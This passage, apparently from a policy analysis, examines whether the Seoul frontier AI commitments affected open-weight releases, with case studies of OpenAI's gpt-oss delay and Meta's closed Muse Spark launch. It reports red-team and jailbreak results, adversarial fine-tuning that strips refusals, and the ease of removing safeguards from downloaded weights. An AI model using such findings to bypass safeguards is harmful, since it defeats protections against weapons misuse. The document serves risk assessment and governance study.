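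xAI is an example pointing the other way. Its draft framework, published in February 2025, contained specific capability thresholds. In July xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattack, and in August it published a final framework without them, according to Stelling and colleagues. The thresholds were only a draft and Grok 4 was a hosted model, so xAI did not break a settled rule about weights. But if xAI had treated the draft as binding, it should have affected the July release.

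### Which signatories could show an effect

A signatory can provide evidence of an effect on open-weight releases only if it publishes weights. For a threshold to have caused that effect, the signatory's framework must also have a rule that could stop a release. The table below starts with the companies that meet both conditions. A company counts as releasing weights if it or a subsidiary has published a language model for download, even if it withholds the weights of its strongest models, as Google does with Gemini. The last column follows METR's December 2025 comparison, and "can halt deployment" means a general rule that would cover every kind of release, including downloads.

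| Signatory | Framework published | Releases weights? | Rule that could stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Yes | Can halt deployment |
| Google | May 2024 | Yes | Can halt deployment; also has wording on open weights |
| Naver | June 2024 | Yes | Can halt deployment, but no capability threshold |
| Meta | February 2025 | Yes | Can halt deployment |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft), August 2025 (final) | Yes | Can halt deployment |
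| Amazon | After Seoul, by December 2025 | Yes | Can halt deployment |
| G42 | After Seoul, by December 2025 | Yes | Can halt deployment |
| Microsoft | After Seoul, by December 2025 | Yes | Can halt deployment |
| Cohere | After Seoul, by December 2025 | Yes | None |
| NVIDIA | By December 2025 | Yes | Can halt development only |
| IBM | No, only a summary of its governance | Yes | No framework |
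| MiniMax | No | Yes | No framework |
| Mistral AI | No | Yes | No framework |
| Technology Innovation Institute | No | Yes | No framework |
| Zhipu.ai (Z.ai) | No | Yes | No framework |
| 01.ai | No | Yes | No framework |
| Anthropic | September 2023 | No | Can halt deployment |
| Magic | July 2024 | None known | Can halt development only |
| Inflection AI | No | None known | No framework |
| Samsung | No, only a framework for on-device AI | Research models at most | No framework for severe risks |

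Sixteen of the twenty signatories release weights, and in December 2025 eight of those sixteen had a published rule that could have stopped a release. Anthropic has one of the most detailed frameworks, but its case can't show whether signing changed a release because it has no open-weight releases.

Some of the eight are less likely than others to show an effect of signing. OpenAI and Google wrote their frameworks before Seoul, so signing could have affected their releases mainly by making them more reluctant to override their existing rules. OpenAI has also had few chances to show this reluctance, since the open-weight models it released in 2025 were its first since 2019, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

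That leaves six companies whose first frameworks came after Seoul: Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI. Naver's rule has no capability threshold, so it is hard to tell when it would apply. The trackers disagree about xAI. METR says xAI has both thresholds and conditions for halting deployment, while the Future of Life Institute concludes that no procedure connects a breach of those thresholds to a decision about deployment. A threshold adopted under the Seoul commitments could most plausibly have stopped an open-weight release at the other four companies, Amazon, G42, Meta and Microsoft.

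Even there, the rules leave companies some discretion. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the AI governance research centre GovAI, lists Amazon, Meta and Microsoft among six companies whose frameworks consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose. This comparison is often sensible, but once a rival has published the weights of a similar model, it lets a company conclude that publishing its own would add little danger, so each release makes the next one easier to justify. Similarly, under Google's February 2025 framework, the company's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

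None of these general rules solves the problem that safeguards are easier to remove from a downloaded model than from a hosted one. Tse, Galeev and colleagues wrote in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) that nobody had yet articulated risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. They argue that developers of such models should set more conservative capability thresholds for taking action, because they lose most of their other controls at release. Three of the framework's eight contributors work at Z.ai, a signatory that has published no framework of its own. Their work may influence what Z.ai does, but it is guidance for open-weight developers in general, while the Seoul commitments call for each company to set its own thresholds.

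### What a missing threshold rules out

The best argument for using the trackers as evidence is that a company can't act on a threshold it doesn't have. A threshold that a company adopted because it signed would have to appear in its framework, so a missing threshold counts against the commitments having changed its releases, though a published one doesn't prove that they did. On METR's count, nine signatories that release weights have no published capability thresholds. IBM, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai and 01.ai have published no framework for severe risks, and the frameworks of Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA contain no capability thresholds. The result is less certain for the last three, because the Seoul text also allows thresholds based on estimated risk, which METR's count doesn't cover. If Mistral AI cancelled an open-weight release, its lack of a published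 threshold would be a good reason to look first for a commercial explanation. The trackers also date the frameworks, so they can show whether a company had a threshold early enough to affect a given release.

Passing the test is much weaker evidence. Under Amazon's framework, a threshold may have stopped an Amazon model, but whether one did depends on what the company's tests found and what its managers then decided, and the trackers record neither. The grades don't help much either, because Stelling and colleagues assess whether a framework includes a process, not whether the process is good. They would credit a company for defining thresholds even if it had set them too high to matter.

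The test can also fail a company wrongly, because trackers see only what companies publish. Mistral AI has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires developers of the riskiest models to give regulators a safety framework. Mistral may therefore have thresholds that METR and the Future of Life Institute can't see. If it ever holds back a model because of those thresholds, the European code would be a more likely cause than the Seoul commitments.

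## OpenAI's delay of gpt-oss in 2025

On 11 July 2025 OpenAI postponed the launch of an open-weight language model a few days before it was due, saying it needed more time for safety tests. It published the weights on 5 August, as gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. The case is unusual because OpenAI had already chosen a launch week, and outsiders can rarely see what a company would otherwise have released and when. The delay was probably for safety, and OpenAI's own risk threshold may have prompted it. The Seoul commitments very probably did not cause the delay, because OpenAI had a similar threshold, and had promised the kind of test it ran, before it signed them.

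### The plan and the two delays

On 31 March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would release its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019 within months. Altman promised to evaluate the model under OpenAI's safety framework, "like we would for any other model", and to do extra work because people would modify it after release, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is planning on launching its first open-weight model in years* (2025). OpenAI had therefore committed to some testing that accounted for modification more than three months before it delayed the release for safety reasons.

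Altman first postponed the model on 10 June, from June to "later this summer", for a reason unrelated to safety. In a post quoted by Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is delaying its next model* (2025), he wrote that researchers had done something "unexpected and quite amazing" that needed a bit longer.

By 10 July the press expected a launch the following week. The next day Altman confirmed that this had been the plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). He postponed the launch again, this time to "run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas", and gave no new date. Aidan Clark, a research leader at OpenAI, called the model phenomenal but added, "This one can't be deprecated", meaning that OpenAI could not withdraw it later.

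The release on 5 August came about three weeks after the cancelled launch.

### What a "High" rating would have meant

OpenAI tested the model under the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025. The framework tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). A model reaches the "High" threshold if it would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

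In biology and chemistry, a model rated High gives someone with only basic technical training meaningfully more help towards making a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. In cybersecurity, it removes a bottleneck on large-scale attacks, for example by carrying out whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets.

OpenAI can still deploy a model rated High if safeguards reduce the risk enough. Its framework describes three kinds of protection against malicious users: making the model hard to misuse, monitoring how people use it, and giving access only to people OpenAI trusts. None of these works reliably once the weights are public, so a High rating would probably have kept OpenAI from publishing gpt-oss, although the framework doesn't explicitly ban releasing the weights of such a model.

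As an exception, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High model without comparable ones. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, then announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

Under the framework, releasing an existing model's weights can require a new assessment, and testers should fine-tune a model if its weights will become public. For gpt-oss, OpenAI asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model until it reached High in biology or cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. The framework did not clearly require the comparison with other open models for a model below High.

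The biology result mattered more than it would have a few months earlier. On 17 July, six days after the second delay, OpenAI published the safety report for ChatGPT agent, a hosted product that it treated as High in biology. In OpenAI's paper on the gpt-oss tests, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) cite that rating as a reason to examine gpt-oss's biological capabilities especially closely.

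### What the tests found

OpenAI tested the ordinary model and versions it had adversarially fine-tuned as a skilled, well-funded attacker might. It compared them with o3, a hosted OpenAI model it had already judged to be below High. For biology, it also compared them with three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. The table shows the results for the adversarially fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss-120b.

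| Test | Against o3 | Against the open models | Against human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical laboratory knowledge | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 | Below the experts' consensus score of 80% |
| Finding errors in published lab protocols (ProtocolQA) | Lower | Slightly above R1-0528 | Below the median expert's 42% |
| Long written answers about biological threats | Lower | Too close to all three to separate | Above the experts' baseline of about 20% |
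| Finding errors in unpublished lab protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | Lower | Above all three | Below the 80th-percentile expert's 36.4% |
| Biology tests run with SecureBio, an outside nonprofit | Similar on average | 3 to 5 points above R1-0528; the other two not tested | No overall comparison |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | Three points lower | Not compared | OpenAI expected a professional to solve most |
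| Attacks on simulated networks | Both solved none unaided | Not compared | OpenAI expected a professional to solve all |

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel that reviews such tests, concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in either area, even after the adversarial fine-tuning. The model did well on written biology questions but fell short on complex laboratory troubleshooting, and it could not interpret images, which limits its usefulness in a lab. OpenAI did not adversarially fine-tune it for AI self-improvement because the model was far from High there and further training seemed unlikely to close the gap.

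In cybersecurity, the model seemed to be well below High, since it could not break into even the easier simulated networks without help. The margin was smaller in biology, where the fine-tuned model came close to o3 and OpenAI was already treating a newer product as High. Wallace and colleagues call the model's average performance in SecureBio's results similar to o3's, while OpenAI's model card puts it below o3 in reliability and depth. The researchers acknowledge that some results were noisy and that they may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve, so the tests don't rule out that someone could bring the model to High.

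OpenAI's summary of the comparison with other open models is more favourable to gpt-oss than the results are. After adversarial fine-tuning, gpt-oss was generally the most capable open model in biology. But OpenAI had not fine-tuned the other companies' models in the same way, so the tests probably understated what an attacker could do with them and exaggerated gpt-oss's lead. In the fairest comparison, which used the ordinary version of gpt-oss without web browsing, at least one other open model scored about as well on most tests.

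The timing of other companies' releases helped OpenAI's case. SecureBio compared gpt-oss with R1-0528, then the strongest open model, and found the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally better. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out after SecureBio finished. OpenAI added them to its own comparisons and concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on such comparisons alone, because a series of small improvements could bring open models to High.

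### What the outside reviewers changed

Before the release, OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its adversarial testing: SecureBio, METR and Daniel Kang, a researcher who studies cyberattacks by AI agents. They read an early draft of the paper, received unpublished details of the methods and had an hour to question the researchers.

They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as urgent. According to the model card, these led OpenAI to:

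- strengthen the adversarial fine-tuning and check that it was getting the most out of the model
- add a new test of laboratory troubleshooting, with material that the model could not have seen in training
- update an old virology test and run a text-only version, so that models could be compared fairly
- rerun o3 on ProtocolQA with certain websites blocked
- count refusals separately from genuine failures
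- try a stronger set-up for the hacking tests
- explain its human baselines and its assumptions about attackers with few resources

OpenAI turned down three urgent recommendations. One was to rerun every test with a more elaborate set-up, which OpenAI declined to do because partial trials had suggested little gain. Another was to calculate how much an open model could add to a hosted one that refuses dangerous requests. OpenAI declined because its hosted models had rarely refused the harmless stand-in tasks used in most of the tests.

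The third was to stop using ProtocolQA to decide whether a model had reached High, because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI replied that dropping the test would leave a major gap. Dropping it would also have weakened the case for a rating below High, because ProtocolQA was a required part of the assessment and gpt-oss had scored below the experts on it. But the model also fell short on TroubleshootingBench, so the rating did not depend on ProtocolQA alone.

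The review improved the evidence, but none of the changes OpenAI listed altered the model that people would download. OpenAI asked the reviewers to assess its testing methods, and does not report asking them whether it should release the weights. It also left some of the search for problems until after the release. Its release announcement, *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), offered $500,000 in prizes to people who found new safety issues.

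### What changed in the model

The safety measures OpenAI describes for gpt-oss were part of the model's training and do not look like responses to the July tests.

OpenAI's earliest safety measure for gpt-oss was to filter the data for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. It removed some harmful material, especially about biological threats, with filters it had built for GPT-4o, and cut several biology-related datasets by about half. It had not made that cut for o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability, so the cut may have been a precaution for the open release. Wallace and colleagues do not explain the difference.

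The cut seems to have had little effect, since gpt-oss and o4-mini did about equally well in biology after the researchers trained both to stop refusing.

After pre-training, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse dangerous requests and resist attempts to bypass its refusals, using methods similar to those it used for its hosted models. This training was also part of OpenAI's normal process.

OpenAI may have made small changes to the model during the delay. Wallace and colleagues tested a nearly finished version and say that the final one had similar capabilities. OpenAI could have adjusted the model's refusals without affecting its capabilities much, but it describes no such change. It also left at least one known weakness in place. Both gpt-oss models were worse than o4-mini at stopping users from overriding a developer's instructions, and OpenAI wrote that it needed more research to understand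 why.

The delay therefore changed when people could download the model, but there is no public evidence that it changed what they downloaded.

### Was it a delay for safety?

OpenAI probably did delay gpt-oss for safety testing. It called off a launch that was days away and immediately gave that reason, before it could know the test results. It had given a different reason for a delay a month earlier, so it was not citing safety every time it missed a date. It later published detailed results, including tests of the risk from others modifying the model, which Altman had mentioned in March.

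Phillips, in *OpenAI delays its first open-source AI model in years challenging DeepSeek*, saw the delay as a sign that OpenAI was struggling to keep up with Chinese open models. Competition gave OpenAI a reason to release quickly, but it could also have caused a delay if the model looked weak beside Kimi K2 and OpenAI wanted to improve it. However, SecureBio had finished testing a nearly final gpt-oss before Kimi K2 came out, and the version OpenAI released had similar capabilities. This is some evidence against that explanation, since any improvements OpenAI made during the delay seem to have been small.

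OpenAI could also have been finishing other work, such as preparing the many companies that would host the model at launch. It has not published a record of what its staff did between 11 July and 5 August, so outsiders can't tell how much of that time they spent on safety. News stories that repeat the safety explanation, such as heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*, add little evidence for it, because Altman's post appears to be the original source.

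It is also unclear which tests OpenAI ran because of the delay. Adversarial testing seems to have started well before it. The paper's bibliography lists access dates of 16 May 2025 for a hacking competition's website and 1 August for another benchmark. Researchers often reuse old references, so the May date is only a hint that the work was under way by then. The comparisons with Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking are more likely to have been done during the delay, because OpenAI added those models after SecureBio had finished.

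### Did a threshold cause the delay?

The High threshold clearly shaped the tests. OpenAI promised in March to apply its framework, tested whether an attacker could bring the model to High, and had its Safety Advisory Group review the results. Wallace and colleagues write that their results "contributed to our decision to release the model", and OpenAI said something similar in its announcement. A bad result might therefore have stopped the release.

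It is harder to establish whether the threshold also caused the delay. A threshold can delay a model that never crosses it, because the company may need more time to rule out that possibility. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend deeper research before a deployment decision if it is not satisfied with the first results. Altman's "additional safety tests" would fit such a request well, particularly because OpenAI first had to deal with a High rating that same month, for ChatGPT agent.

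But Altman did not mention the framework on 11 July, and "high-risk areas" may have no connection to the High threshold. Clark's remark suggests a simpler motive. OpenAI could not take the weights back after release, so it may have wanted to check them again even without a formal threshold. OpenAI also compared a model it had found to be below High with other open models, which suggests a concern broader than the threshold.

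A threshold was therefore a plausible cause of the delay, and perhaps the most likely one, but the public evidence does not establish it. OpenAI probably has stronger evidence internally, because the framework requires it to document the reports the Safety Advisory Group receives and the group's decisions and reasoning. A record from early July showing that the group asked for more tests because it could not yet rule out a High rating would nearly settle the question.

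The threshold could also have had an effect much earlier, when OpenAI chose which model to make public. The larger gpt-oss was roughly as capable as o4-mini and weaker than o3, so it was never very likely to reach High. Both safety and commercial interests might have influenced that choice. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the open models as complementary to the company's other products. A free model as strong as OpenAI's best would have competed with the ones it sells.

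### Did the Seoul commitments cause it?

Signing the Seoul commitments very probably did not change the gpt-oss release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which predates Seoul, already had a High risk level for biological and cyber threats and barred deployment of any model that remained above "medium" after safeguards. OpenAI also promised in it to test versions fine-tuned for misuse, so that it would see the worst case it knew of.

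In March 2024, two months before it signed, OpenAI (2024) applied the same reasoning to open weights in a submission to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency. OpenAI called the framework useful for assessing releases of any kind, and argued that tests of an open-weight model should cover the ways malicious users could modify it, such as fine-tuning. The gpt-oss model card quotes this submission as a statement of OpenAI's "longstanding views".

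The 2025 framework was published after Seoul and is more explicit than the 2023 one about releasing weights. Its threshold also differs in detail. But its instruction to fine-tune a model before publishing the weights follows what OpenAI had proposed to the American government before Seoul, which makes it harder to credit Seoul with the stricter parts. The 2025 framework also loosened at least one rule, by allowing OpenAI to relax safeguards if a competitor had released a High model without them.

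OpenAI's statements about Seoul support the same conclusion. On the day it signed, OpenAI described the commitments as "aligning with steps we have already taken". *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), which OpenAI prepared for the Paris summit, again pointed to the framework from December 2023, presenting an existing policy as the way the company was keeping its promise.

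The model card, the research paper, the release announcement and the 2025 framework never mention Seoul. This is only weak evidence that the commitments had no influence, but the documents discuss the reasons for testing and release at length and attribute the tests to OpenAI's framework and its earlier views on open weights.

The commitments may have influenced OpenAI in one indirect way, through Meta. In a footnote to its 2025 framework, OpenAI credits Meta's framework, published just before the Seoul deadline, with helping to shape its own criteria for which capabilities to track. This could hardly have affected the gpt-oss tests, however, since OpenAI had tracked biological and cyber threats from the beginning.

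Without the Seoul commitments, OpenAI would most likely have run the same kind of tests, and if those tests caused the delay, it would probably still have delayed the release. Signing might still have made OpenAI less willing to override its own threshold, but the gpt-oss case can't show whether it did, because the model never reached the High threshold.

### What OpenAI has released since

OpenAI has since released more open weights, but apparently no general-purpose successor to gpt-oss. In October 2025 it released gpt-oss-safeguard, versions of the two gpt-oss models fine-tuned to check content against a written policy. In May 2026, users of its forum were still asking for a new general model in the thread *Requests to open source additional OpenAI models*. In August 2026, OpenAI was still using gpt-oss-120b to measure the speed of its own chip (*Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading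 speed and efficiency in AI inference*). The new models OpenAI listed in its releases between late September and early November 2026 were all hosted.

OpenAI is not known to have delayed or cancelled any other open-weight model because of a threshold. It may have decided that a successor was too dangerous, or preferred to sell access to its newer models.

A new model would probably come closer to the High threshold than gpt-oss did. Wallace and colleagues warned in 2025 that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. They thought developers would then need new ways to keep releases safe, such as making models harder to fine-tune for dangerous tasks, and that society would need better defences.

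## Meta's decision to withhold the weights of Muse Spark

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 without publishing its weights, after three years of publishing the weights of its main language models. The Seoul commitments are more likely to have affected this decision than any other release decision, because it broke with Meta's earlier practice and Meta wrote its first safety framework only after signing. In Meta's tests, Muse Spark reached "high" chemical and biological risk before safeguards, and Meta's framework makes an open-weight release very hard to justify at that level. But Meta also had commercial reasons to withhold the weights, and its launch announcements did not mention safety as a reason for doing so.

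Meta's threshold would probably have stopped an open release of Muse Spark if the company had attempted one. There is much less evidence that Meta wanted to release the weights, and by 2026 California law would have required it to adopt some threshold even if it had never signed the Seoul commitments.

### From Llama to Muse

Meta began its Llama series of open-weight models in February 2023. According to an August article in Fortune (2026), the series gave Meta influence over what other developers built, while rivals earned more by selling access to closed models.

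Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had long allowed for exceptions to open release. Fortune (2025) cites a 2024 podcast in which he said that a significant change in what AI could do might make open-sourcing it unsafe. The podcast was probably his interview with Dwarkesh Patel in April 2024, a month before Meta signed in Seoul. In July 2025 he went further and said that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced as it worked towards superintelligence.

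When Zuckerberg made that second statement in July 2025, Meta was just starting to rebuild its methods for training models. It had hired Alexandr Wang, the co-founder of the data company Scale AI, to lead a new group called Meta Superintelligence Labs, which spent the next nine months on this work. Muse Spark was the first result. Zuckerberg is very unlikely to have been thinking of tests of Muse Spark when he made the statement, so Meta was already moving away from open release by default before it knew how dangerous this model would be.

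At launch, Muse Spark was available through the Meta AI app and website, and to a few selected partners through a programming interface. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called the closed model a pivot from the company's earlier strategy. The same day, Zuckerberg wrote that the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). In October, Meta opened a weaker Muse model but kept its strongest one closed, according to Constantin's *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (2026).

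### How Meta's rules changed

Meta published its first safety framework, the Frontier AI Framework, on 3 February 2025, a week before the Seoul deadline. The framework defined frontier AI as models that "exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", which is the Seoul definition without the words "match or". The similar wording is only weak evidence that Meta worked from the Seoul text, because governments had used almost the same phrase in the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023. The omission also made Meta's definition narrower than the one it had signed, since, read literally, it did not cover a model that only equalled the most advanced ones.

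On 7 April 2026, the day before it launched Muse Spark, Meta replaced this framework with a second version, renamed the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. A change log at the end lists the main differences.

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Measure at the "critical" level | "Stop" | "Develop with Mitigations" |
| Measure at the "high" level | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
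| Measure at "moderate or lower" | "Release" | "Deploy" |
| Main standard for a high or critical rating | The model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe | The model would "substantially contribute to" one |
| Models covered | Those that exceed the most advanced models | Those likely to exceed Meta's own earlier models in a dangerous area, among others, and those trained with at least 10^26 operations |

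Meta made it easier for a model to be rated high and softened the headline rule for models with that rating. A model must be an essential controlling factor in a catastrophe to "uniquely enable" it, but only a material factor to be one that "substantially contributes". The first framework, from 2025, said not to release a high-risk model, though it allowed release once mitigations had reduced the risk to moderate. Meta may now deploy such a model "only if sufficient mitigations are defined, implemented and validated" to bring the risk down to moderate or lower, so the two rules differ less than their wording suggests.

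The new framework does not ban publishing the weights of a high-risk model. It treats an "open release", defined as "releasing weights externally for open research and/or development", as one kind of deployment, with extra conditions. If Meta is considering an open release, it will carry out "domain-specific capability training to attempt to upper bound the capabilities of the model", which means training the model in the dangerous subject to estimate how good an attacker could make it. When Meta tests its safeguards for such a release, it will consider "adversaries capable of modifying model behavior through continued training".

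In chemistry and biology, if a model is high-risk before mitigation, Meta will not deploy it externally without "strong additional evidence that mitigations are sufficiently robust to adversarial attacks". Meta also promises to update a model's published safety report if the model moves "from a closed deployment to an open release".

Together, these conditions allow Meta to release a high-risk model's weights only if the model's safeguards survive fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues found that enough fine-tuning will undo any model's safeguards, so the conditions, though not written as a ban, come close to one with the safeguards now available.

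### What Meta found in Muse Spark

Meta's launch announcements referred readers to a detailed safety report, and the published report is dated 28 April, twenty days after the launch. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* rates the model before and after safeguards in three areas: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control over the AI.

Only chemistry and biology reached the high level before safeguards. Muse Spark scored substantially above human experts on tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. It also did well on tests of "bottlenecks", the practical steps in acquiring, making and delivering a weapon. Meta concluded that it could not rule out that the model would contribute substantially to one of the threat scenarios in its framework. This is a cautious finding, since Meta does not report having shown that the model would help someone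 make a weapon.

Meta compared Muse Spark on the bottleneck tests with three open-weight models, which it did not name. Higher scores mean greater capability.

| Bottleneck test | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| Carrying out an attack | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

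Anyone could already download Model A, which did better than Muse Spark on biological threats and equally well on carrying out an attack. A company that wanted to publish Muse Spark could have used these results to argue that its release would add little danger. OpenAI had made a similar argument for gpt-oss, and according to GovAI, Meta's framework also allows one. The chemical results would have been harder to reconcile with this argument.

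Meta rated the residual risk after safeguards as "moderate or lower" and concluded that it could serve the model within its assistant, Meta AI. The rating applies only to that setting. Meta did not test malicious fine-tuning, because it assumed "a user without access to model weights". It also postponed a full assessment of whether the model could help experts develop new kinds of biological weapons. It will carry out that assessment when a future deployment requires it, as a release of weights surely would.

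### Why the safeguards would not survive a download

To protect against chemical and biological misuse of Muse Spark, Meta filtered the training data, trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, and put filters around it in the Meta AI product. Meta also watches for people who repeatedly try to misuse the assistant, and analyses users' activity over long periods for signs that someone is working on a weapon.

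Someone with the weights could run Muse Spark without the outer filters and monitoring, and could fine-tune away the refusals. Only the data filtering would be hard to reverse. But Meta presumably tested a model already trained on filtered data, and that model still reached the high level, so filtering alone was not enough to keep it below the threshold.

Meta's report says that Muse Spark refused or answered safely 98% of the time on BioTIER, a set of dangerous biology questions. Meta's framework gives 80% as an example of an acceptable score, or 40% when testers use known tricks for getting around refusals. However, Meta measured the 98% on the complete Meta AI system, including filters that a downloader would not have, so the result is good evidence about the assistant but little evidence about the weights alone.

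An outside team hired to attack the hosted model found a handful of ways to make it break its rules, and Meta fixed most of them in the Meta AI assistant before launch. In a separate test of the model's general content rules, an automated attacker that adapted over several turns of conversation succeeded 44.6% of the time against the model without Meta AI's extra protections. Meta can keep fixing weaknesses in its own product, but if it released the weights, it couldn't make people who had downloaded them install the fixes.

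Meta was therefore consistent in calling the hosted model safe and the weights unsafe to publish. In June, Meta (2026) again relied on strong refusals when it released Muse Spark's Contemplating mode, in which several copies of the model reason in parallel. This release, too, was only within Meta AI.

### The reason Meta gave, and when

None of Meta's three launch-day announcements gives safety as the reason for withholding the weights. In the company newsroom, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes a model "purpose-built for Meta's products" and says "we hope to open-source future versions of the model". The longer technical post, also titled *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), does not discuss the weights. It reports that the model is within safe margins "given its deployment context", which hints that it might not be in another context.

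The third announcement, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), was entirely about safety. Meta said the new framework covers open models, models with controlled API access, and closed models. It did not say that Muse Spark had failed the conditions for an open release, though this announcement would have been a natural place to do so.

The safety report rates the model as high-risk before safeguards. Its abstract, risk summary and account of governance explain why Meta judged the model safe enough for its assistant, but none of them presents the closed weights as a response to the chemical and biological findings. The table of contents lists no section on whether to release the weights.

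Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, gave the safety explanation in a long interview on the technology podcast Core Memory, published on 13 May, five weeks after the launch. Core Memory's *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck* (2026) presents the episode as the first time Wang had spoken about the model, and says that Wang tried hard to convince the hosts that Meta could catch up with its rivals. According to written summaries of the interview, Wang said that safety checks had made Muse Spark "not suitable for open sourcing", though the exact wording may be the summarisers' own.

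The weights were a small part of the conversation. According to SuanNi's *Alexandr Wang on Meta*, Wang also discussed the failings of Llama 4, the organisation of the new lab and the welfare of AI models, and called Muse Spark an appetizer.

Wang was more specific in an interview with Bloomberg. The telecomlive article *Meta's highest paid employee Alexandr Wang 'admits' the company's previous AI policy* quotes him as saying that the model "triggered some high risk areas in the course of early training", particularly biological risk. He added that several other risks were elevated and that other AI companies were running into the same problem.

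The biological part of this account matches Meta's report, which was published before the Core Memory interview. The remark about other risks is less consistent with the report, which rates cyberattack and loss of control as "moderate or lower". However, a risk can rise without reaching the high level, and an early version of the model may have behaved differently from the one Meta launched.

Wang would know why Meta made the decision but also had an interest in defending it. Under Meta's framework, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk assign each model's risk level, and either of them can approve a deployment, so Wang helped to make the decision. But Wang was also defending a closed model from a company famous for open ones, and "too dangerous to publish" is a flattering description of a model that people might otherwise see as a late attempt to catch up.

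### The commercial explanation

Meta had good business reasons to keep Muse Spark closed. It was spending heavily on AI research and computing, including a large data centre called Hyperion, and had hired Wang in a deal that Core Memory values at $14 billion. Publishing the weights would have let competitors build on the model for free. They might also have learned from its design, since Meta had found how to match its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the computing power, a figure given in both Meta's technical post and Fortune's launch-day article (2026).

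Meta also had a product to build around Muse Spark, which was to power the assistant in WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and Meta's smart glasses. It offered selected partners access to the model through an API, a first step towards charging for its models, which it had previously given away.

However, Meta's product strategy is a better explanation for building Muse Spark than for withholding its weights. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told Big Technology that having a top model "doesn't mean you win", and that Meta's advantage comes from combining the model with products, distribution and consumer experience. If that is right, releasing the weights would hurt Meta's business less than it would hurt a company that mainly sells access to models, because competitors who used the weights would still lack Instagram's audience. Meta also had those products when it published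 the Llama models.

The size of Meta's investment and what it gained from releasing weights had both changed. The open Llama series had attracted developers, but by 2026 Ars Technica was describing its reception among users and in independent rankings as middling. Meta may have decided that it was paying for models that mostly helped other companies.

Press reports before the launch described a plan to keep Meta's largest models closed. If the reports were right, Meta was probably considering closed weights before it had final safety results for Muse Spark. It is unclear whether the plan covered Muse Spark. Meta described the model as "small and fast by design" and said that larger ones were in development, but it was also Meta's most powerful model at the time.

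Commercial and safety motives could also have reinforced each other. An executive who expected to earn more from a closed model would have had little reason to challenge a high risk rating or to pay for research into safeguards that might survive fine-tuning.

### Did a threshold block the release?

Meta's threshold was very probably an obstacle to an open release. Meta assessed Muse Spark as high-risk before safeguards, and it had no public evidence of safeguards that would still work once people could retrain the model. Publishing the weights on 8 April would have broken the framework Meta had issued the day before, unless Meta had argued that existing open models made the extra danger negligible.

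That still doesn't show that the threshold caused the decision. Meta never announced a date for publishing Muse Spark's weights, so outsiders can't point to a cancelled plan, as they can for gpt-oss. The best substitute is Meta's record of releasing the weights of its main models, but that record predates the new lab, the new strategy and Zuckerberg's warning of July 2025. By April 2026, it was no longer a reliable guide to what Meta would have done with a safer model.

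The lack of fine-tuning tests suggests that Meta was not seriously considering an open release when it completed the assessment. Meta's framework requires these tests for any model whose weights it might publish, and OpenAI ran them for gpt-oss. This would make sense if Meta had already chosen a closed product for business reasons and tested only what that product needed.

However, Meta could have had an innocent reason. If early tests had already put the unprotected model at the high level, further training in biology could only have confirmed that result or made it worse, so Meta could reasonably have dropped the idea of an open release then and saved the cost of that training. Wang's remark about early training supports this order of events, but Meta has published no dated test result or decision from that period.

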